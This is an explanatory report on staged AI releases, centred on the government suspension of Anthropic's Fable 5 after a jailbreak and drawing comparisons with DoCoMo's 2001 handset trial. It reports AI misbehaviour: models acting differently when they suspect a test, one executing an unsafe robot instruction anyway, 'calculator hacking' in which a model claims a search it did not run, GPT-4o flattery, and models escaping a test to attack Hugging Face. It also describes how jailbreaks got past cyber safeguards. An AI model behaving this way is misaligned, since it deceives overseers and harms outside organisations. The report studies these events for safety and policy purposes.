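Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which it described as "two configurations" of the same new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing. The split let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities widely while restricting the hacking skill that had led the company to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April.

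The split depends on classifiers that block dangerous-looking requests and answers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups:

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit for a security test | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
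| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches | Allow |

Classifiers can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

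Anthropic also warned at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks, and testers had already found some. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. But Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

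### From release to suspension in three days

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

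On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic about a reported jailbreak. A source familiar with the calls said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic, however, said that officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

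At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could have access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

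| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department imposes controls | None | None |
| 26 June | Department approves a list of organisations | None | More than 100 US institutions regain access |
| 30 June | Department lifts the controls | None until the next day | Approved US organisations |
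| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | General public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The figure of more than 100 institutions comes from the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June also exempted the approved organisations' foreign employees, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

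Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### How serious the jailbreak was

The report that alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon"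 (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only allowed routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

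Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the suspension, objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard industry-wide would essentially stop all new frontier model releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the jailbreak harmless, but independent experts agreed with the company. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research, wrote that it showed ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

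That judgement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's marketing, which presented Mythos 5 at launch as the model with the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The government had a better argument about the safeguards than about the flaws the researchers found. Anthropic could justify selling Fable 5 to the public only if its filters worked, and outsiders had got past part of them within three days. A technique that gets a harmless task past the filters might, with more effort, get a harmful one past them too. On 12 June officials may not have known whether this technique could do that. That uncertainty could justify a short pause while experts tested the technique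 and its variants, but the suspension lasted almost three weeks.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, and had not needed a review by other departments. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, CAISI either changed its mind after more testing or thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

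Critics also suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the government had imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same jailbreak worked on it. However, OpenAI did limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, at the government's request. This delayed the model's public launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

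### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* described the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

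US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. It is less clear that Anthropic releases any technology when somebody uses Fable 5, because the user receives answers but not the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

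Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered the possible reply that a rival could collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train a copy. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model through its answers would not make every conversation an export.

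Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. To ban all foreign use on that theory, the government would still need evidence that Anthropic's filters let such answers through. Mayer Brown also thought the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but found no precedent for restricting people from every country because of that fear.

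On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

### A new filter, and more refusals

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the answers in the remaining cases might not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8.

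The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, even a small error rate affects many of them. If users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the jailbreak, a filter that catches 99% of attacks will stop 99. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, it will divert about 5,000 of them, or about 50 for every attack it stops.

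Moussouris criticised this trade-off in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that finding and fixing bugs is defenders' daily work, so the extra refusals hinder them, while attackers can use foreign or open models. Most of the organisations affected would also never qualify for Mythos 5. Her objection is strong if weaker models can do everything the jailbreak unlocked, because the filter then prevents little harm. It is less convincing if the same technique could have unlocked more dangerous abilities.

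Users complained within days that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic later changed its biology safeguards and reported substantially fewer false alarms.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things:

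- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores together determine a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, but can't lower it.

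Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The jailbreak in the Amazon report would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of it is accurate. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's argument against the suspension. It is a reasonable way to measure the harm from one finding, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's case for releasing the full GPT-2. A jailbreak's rating falls each time a competitor releases a model with similar abilities, even if the total danger has grown. Assessors who stop at a capability gain of zero could also overlook what a variant of the technique might do.

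CNAS proposed a similar scale but wanted the government to apply it. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. That process would have settled the main factual question about Fable 5, and the findings would have been easier to trust because the agencies had no product to sell.

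Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would assign staff to work with government testers and report significant jailbreaks quickly. But the government had already taken part in testing Fable 5, so earlier access would help most if the two sides also agreed beforehand on what test result should stop a release.

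The promise may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) called the result an ad hoc licensing regime. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, doubted that any repair would last. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that controls that are too loose let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while overly strict ones push customers towards foreign alternatives.

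### Comparison with a handset recall

DoCoMo voluntarily recalled the N2002 phone in November 2001, whereas the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, even though it had formally restricted only foreign users. An export licence depends mainly on who receives a product and what they might do with it, so Lutnick could act without proving that Fable 5 was defective.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer in less than seven hours. DoCoMo could stop selling a phone that quickly, but owners could keep their handsets until they exchanged them and avoid the websites that triggered the fault. Fable 5's users could not choose to keep using the model. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model could also be affected, even if they had never deliberately chosen Fable 5.

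The repairs also differed. A phone owner exchanges a faulty handset for a working one. Anthropic's repair was meant to protect other people from misuse, so its customers got back a model that refused more of their legitimate requests.

Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to find every tool that used the models, redirect it to a substitute, and check whether the substitute complied with their contracts and regulations. Standard service agreements typically don't cover a suspension ordered by a government, so many of these customers probably bore the cost themselves.

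Anthropic had never released Fable 5's weights, so no copies remained in circulation. But the company could not retrieve the answers users had already received or erase knowledge of the jailbreak. Rival models that could find the same flaws also remained available.

The suspension also took a defensive tool away from allied governments, which, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". Unlike most phone recalls, the suspension may have made people who never used the product less safe, if it delayed repairs to software they relied on.

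### Access to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept the two levels of safeguards for its later models. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current public version is available to paying subscribers and developers. In most applications, requests flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards go to Opus 4.8, and those flagged by the biology safeguards go to Opus 5. Developers who build on the model must set up this fallback themselves.

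Mythos 5.2 remains limited to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic, security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a separate life sciences programme. Teams using Fable 5.2 can apply to the same programmes for adjusted safeguards if the filters block their legitimate work. The 30-day data rule for Mythos 5.2 also applies to Fable 5.2 by default, but Anthropic is developing a way to run its safety monitoring on data that stays in the customer's systems.

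## Where the comparison with DoCoMo holds and where it fails

The main cases differ widely on the five questions asked of each.

| Release | Who was admitted first | What they were told | What the company could observe | What went wrong | What it could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMA trial, 2001 | 4,500 chosen applicants | A test, with possible recalls | Network faults, questionnaires | Dropped calls, flat batteries | Handsets, within weeks |
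| GPT-2, 2019 | Public (small models), partners (large ones) | Reasons for each step | Public discussion, partners' findings | Others replicated it | Later steps only |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Anyone with an account | "Research preview" | Conversations | False and biased answers | Access, model version |
| Bing chat, 2023 | People on a waiting list | A preview, model not named | Conversations, ratings | Hostile replies | Long conversations |
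| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Anyone | "Experimental" | Conversations | No safety report at release | Access, model version |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A test group, then everyone | Nothing beforehand | Ratings, return visits | Flattery that users liked | Model version, in about a day |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | The measured attack rate | Use of the extension | Prompt injection in tests | Access, but not leaked documents |
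| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 vetted organisations | Restricted for its hacking skill | Partners' findings | Slow patching, reported intruders | Access |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Vetted defenders, for one day | Rated Critical | Flagged requests | Confusing rollout, excess refusals | Access, functions |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | General public | Some jailbreaks likely | Flagged requests | A jailbreak of disputed severity | Access, within seven hours |

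DoCoMo's procedure carries over to AI fairly well. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a system to a limited group first, and each could have stopped there. The procedure may achieve less when a harm is harder to see than a dropped call or harder to reverse than the sale of a faulty handset.

### What a trial without incidents can show

If a company runs a trial with *n* users and none of them experiences a particular harm, that limits how common the harm is likely to be, though it doesn't prove the harm can't happen.

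If each user independently has a chance *p* of meeting the harm, the chance that all *n* escape it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean trial becomes. To find the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that if none of *n* independent users experiences a harm, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

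Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, took it from *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies now apply the rule to side effects that did not appear in their trials, as regulators require.

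For a trial the size of DoCoMo's, the limit is 3/4,500, or 1 in 1,500. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But if a company opened the product to a billion people, a harm at the 1-in-1,500 rate would affect about 670,000 of them.

This calculation holds only if users notice and report every harm. If they notice and report only a share *d* of cases, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). With one case in ten noticed and reported, a clean trial of 4,500 people rules out only rates above 1 in 150, which would be 6.7 million people among a billion. Nobody has measured that share for AI in general, but one in ten is not an outlandish guess. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests that drug-safety reviewers multiply the cases they have seen by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying zero cases by ten still gives zero, so after a clean trial the correction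 has to be applied to the limit instead. If users never notice a harm, as with much of GPT-4o's flattery, *d* is zero and the trial sets no limit.

At the other extreme, bad phone connections were so common that DoCoMo could have discovered them with a few dozen users, and it needed thousands only to find rarer faults. Yukio Nakano, the trial user who said that about half his calls failed, would have had about a one in 1,000 chance of making ten good calls in a row. Even at the official failure rate of one call in ten, a person making 30 calls had a 96% chance of at least one failure.

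### Where the rule breaks down

The limit of 3/*n* applies to people like those in the trial, and early adopters are unusual. More than three quarters of individual applicants to the FOMA trial were men. ChatGPT was open to anyone, but its early users were much the same. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that economists found typically male first names among roughly 80% of weekly users in early 2023.

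The rule also works for subgroups, but it must use the number of people in the subgroup. If the 2,000 individuals in DoCoMo's trial had the same age distribution as the applicants, about 400 of them were 40 or older. A harm that none of those 400 experienced could still affect up to 1 in 130 people in that age group.

The length of a trial matters as much as its size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. If a harm takes six months to develop, a four-month trial cannot detect it, however many people take part. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may be a harm of this kind.

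The rule also fails when people look for rare failures on purpose. An ordinary customer wants the phone to work, but an attacker can keep trying to make the safeguards fail. If the safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, the rule of three gives an attacker a 95% chance of getting through in about 3,000 attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* says that skilled attackers succeeded about half of the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that is about 7% per attempt, and a hundred attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. Attackers can also publish what works, which makes success common among the people who copy them.

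Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which no handset could do. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, notes that this can bias test results in either direction, since a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

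*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, provides some evidence of the former. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it voiced a suspicion that it was in a test, compared with 39% when it voiced no suspicion. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

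This last problem is a reason for a limited release, because real users give a model real work, whereas laboratory tests are easy for it to recognise. When OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and genuine use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests in every category and mistook only 5.4% of genuine conversations for tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributed this mostly to obvious cues, such as questions in exam format. A release to 1,000 subscribers is therefore more likely than laboratory testing to expose a model that behaves well only when tested.

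### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Developers can learn more from a clean trial than whether the model passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, shows how. It starts from the worry that a model may look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it answers billions of requests.

Their method uses the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A request for instructions to make a poison, sent 1,000 times, might get 999 refusals and one useful answer. The chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour is its elicitation probability. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, and has to measure the probability to learn how close the request came to working.

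Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these grow in a regular way as the number of requests rises. Write each probability as 10<sup>−*k*</sup>, so that a smaller *k* means more danger. The researchers found that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the *k* of the riskiest request by roughly the same factor. Take some made-up figures:

| Number of requests | *k* for the riskiest one | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
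|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

Here *k* shrinks by a quarter at each step. The real method fits a line through the ten highest values in the test instead of using two points, but it extrapolates in the same way.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are accurate enough for a developer to decide which dangers to work on first, but they are a poor basis for declaring a severe risk acceptable, since a risk forecast at 1 in 10,000 may really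 be 1 in 1,000.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that later users would ask the same kinds of question as the test group and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. Both assumptions fail in a real release. They checked their forecasts for increases in scale of at most about a thousandfold, but going from 4,500 users to a billion is an increase of more than 200,000 times. They expected the forecasts to hold for larger increases than they tested, though nobody can easily check that before a release.

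OpenAI took a more direct approach in 2026. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved in these replies. After the release, they compared that rate with the rate in real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

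When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. The simulation's predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

However, the researchers would have done about as well overall by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because most rates had hardly changed. The simulation was useful mainly where a rate did change. It also greatly underestimated one behavior, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blamed differences between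 the simulated and real systems, which they may be able to fix.

Simulations can miss rare failures too. The researchers point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, since the chance is only about 10%. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a function that didn't exist at the time.

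Other groups are trying to find rarer events without running more tests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break one rare event into a series of more likely steps. They find the worst tenth of a model's responses, generate more prompts like the ones that caused them, and repeat the process with the new responses. Three such steps reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, and the researchers needed as few as 200 tests. But they looked only for runaway length and repetition, using artificial prompts, and they warn that their results don't estimate how often anything happens in real use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study it before users encounter it.

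DoCoMo's weekly load tests were a crude way to predict what a larger public would encounter. AI developers now have better tools for this, and they need them more because they often go from a small group to hundreds of millions of users within weeks.

### What a company can take back

A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than a phone service, but the consequences of using it are often no easier to reverse.

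| What the company wants back | AI | Nearest equivalent for FOMA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hosted: yes, within hours | DoCoMo could stop sales, but owners kept their phones |
| A faulty version | Hosted: yes, in about a day | Exchange of handsets, over weeks |
| Downloaded weights | No | None |
| Answers already given | No | E-mail that a faulty phone had erased |
| Attacks already carried out | No | None |
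| Habits and attachments | No, and withdrawal can hurt | Customers who still relied on 3G in 2026 |

The upper rows favour AI, as the quick withdrawals of Fable 5 and the GPT-4o update showed.

DoCoMo's faults were not all visible or easy to undo, either. Customers, not trial users, encountered the data-loss fault that led to the November 2001 recall, and the early version of the 3G standard caused a hidden problem that took years to fix.

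A developer that hosts its model also has records of past conversations. OpenAI can search them for a behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time, as it did with calculator hacking, whereas DoCoMo could not go back and listen to last month's calls when it heard of a new kind of fault. So the developer may later find a harm that no user reported.

The records have gaps, though. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, and everyone who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Privacy is a good reason for most of these exclusions, but they may leave a company knowing least about some of its most consequential users. The records also often don't cover what users do after a conversation. OpenAI may be able to see that a model encouraged someone to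 break off a friendship, but not whether the person did.

Fast withdrawal prevents a smaller share of the harm when detection is slow. Suppose 500 million people use a product and a fault harms one in a million of them each day, or 500 people a day. If the company takes 30 days to notice the fault and one more day to withdraw the model, the fault harms about 15,500 people. Withdrawing the model in an hour instead of a day would spare about 480 of them, but noticing the fault a week earlier would spare 3,500.

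With only 5,000 users, the same fault would probably harm nobody in those 31 days. A cap therefore limits harm even if the company detects none during the trial, which is the best argument for staged release where harms are hidden. But the protection lasts only as long as the cap, and a company that has seen no harm will be tempted to lift it.

With open weights, a developer has neither the quick withdrawal nor the records.

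### People who never joined

The two cases also differ in who suffers from the faults, though this gets less attention. FOMA's faults, such as dropped calls, mostly affected users who had applied for the trial and knew it was one. The main exception was the e-mail failure that spread to i-mode customers in the trial's first days.

That arrangement also gave DoCoMo a reason to fix the faults, because the people who suffered from them were the customers it wanted. Kazunori Hagiwara, who was no longer using his trial phone after two months, said he would neither buy the phone nor recommend it if the problems remained, according to The Japan Times' *DoCoMo's 3G service disappoints users in trial* (2001).

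Misuse of AI differs because it can harm people who don't use the model. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent e-mails may be a satisfied customer. The victims have no subscription to cancel, and they usually can't report the problem to the developer because they don't know that a model was involved. The rule of three doesn't limit the estimated risk to them, because *n* counts only users. A trial in which 4,500 users report no harm could still have caused any amount of harm to other people.

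Limiting the number of users doesn't limit how many other people they can harm. Suppose one of 1,000 trial users is a fraudster who sends 100,000 messages, and one recipient in 1,000 falls for them. The trial would then lead to 100 victims, even though no participant was harmed. For this kind of risk, the choice of users matters more than their number, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI vetted the organisations that first got their best hacking models.

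AI models can harm outsiders even before their release begins. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached more outside organisations and services than OpenAI first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and warning signs had appeared weeks earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Admitting users in stages could not have prevented this harm, because the research model had no users.

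Limited release can also work in outsiders' favour, as Anthropic intended with the head start for defenders. The FOMA trial had no comparable purpose.

### Published criteria and longer stages

None of the companies in the table announced in advance what measured result would let it move to the next stage. An obvious fix is for a company to publish, before each stage, which harm it will look for, how it will look, and what rate of harm would stop the release.

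By the rule of three, a company that sees no cases of a harm among 3,000 users can claim with 95% confidence that the harm affects at most one user in 1,000. A trial of that size is reasonable. To claim at most one in 100,000, the company needs 300,000 users with no cases, or three million if it notices only a tenth of the cases, and a release that large is hardly limited. A criterion based on trial users therefore makes sense for fairly common faults, such as hostile replies or excessive refusals, but for rare and severe harms the criterion has to rest on adversarial testing and forecasts.

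OpenAI has tried something close to this. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at data on its behaviour after release. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and an automated search found none. That percentage is the upper limit the rule of three gives when no cases are found in 100,000 conversations. People were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day by July 2025, and 0.003% of those is 78,000. The researchers suggest that developers publish such predictions and their results in the safety reports that accompany new models. A company that did so would be easier to hold to account, even if its first thresholds were generous.

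A company that writes its own criterion can choose one it expects to pass. In November 2026 California published recommendations, written with outside experts, that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, and the announcement gives no thresholds.

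Longer stages would help with a narrower set of problems, those that take time to develop. If a harm is equally likely in every month of use, the chance of detecting it depends on the number of users multiplied by the number of months. DoCoMo's trial amounted to about 18,000 user-months, so if no user met a particular harm, the estimated upper limit on its rate would be 1 in 6,000 per user per month. A company could get the same result in one month with 18,000 users. But a one-month trial would miss harms that develop in the third month, such as dependence on a chatbot or a slow decline in how carefully people check its answers.

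Delaying a release also makes people who would benefit wait, and rivals may release something similar in the meantime, after which the delay protects people much less. OpenAI's one-day first stage for GPT-6 Astra was too short to learn anything from, but a year would probably be too long for most models, because a better one would replace them before the stage ended. A sensible compromise is to study a small group of consenting users for many months while the general release goes ahead. This wouldn't prevent the early harm, but the company would learn about slow harms sooner than if it waited for lawsuits.

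### Outside monitors

Outsiders could check whether a company is looking for the right harms and whether it stops when it finds them. The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of this kind of outside checking. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that two independent research firms published technical reports in August, alongside OpenAI's own account.

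But OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly given what it knew and when it knew it. That was one of the most important questions, given the warning signs in the preceding weeks. Monitors who depend on a company's permission can confirm how an accident happened, but may be unable to say whether the company should have prevented it.

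Outsiders can do some monitoring without permission. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private records. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. Using the WildChat estimates, they correctly picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. These estimates are weak evidence about any single model, but an outside group could use the same method to compare several companies' models on the same conversations.

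California is trying to make monitors more independent. One recently signed law sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and another creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. It is too early to know whether either law will get auditors access that a company would prefer to refuse.

### Incident reports

California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Members of the public can also file confidential reports through a website run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws with their own incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier*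 (AEI, 2026) compares the three states' laws.

The California law did not cover its first big case, the attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Companies must report only a short list of incidents, such as injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and only when they happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI's models broke out during an evaluation. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them and to let investigators in.

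The exemption exists because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm the state with reports and might discourage testing. That reason no longer applies once a model has left the test environment and broken into somebody else's computers. The law could exempt what happens inside a test and still cover any effect on outsiders. The November recommendations, which followed what the governor's office called dozens of recent escapes from test environments, would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Such an order could work quickly on a hosted model, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but not on downloaded weights.

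*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the California law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the dilemma behind these rules. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The law is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence, but it can do so only if the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

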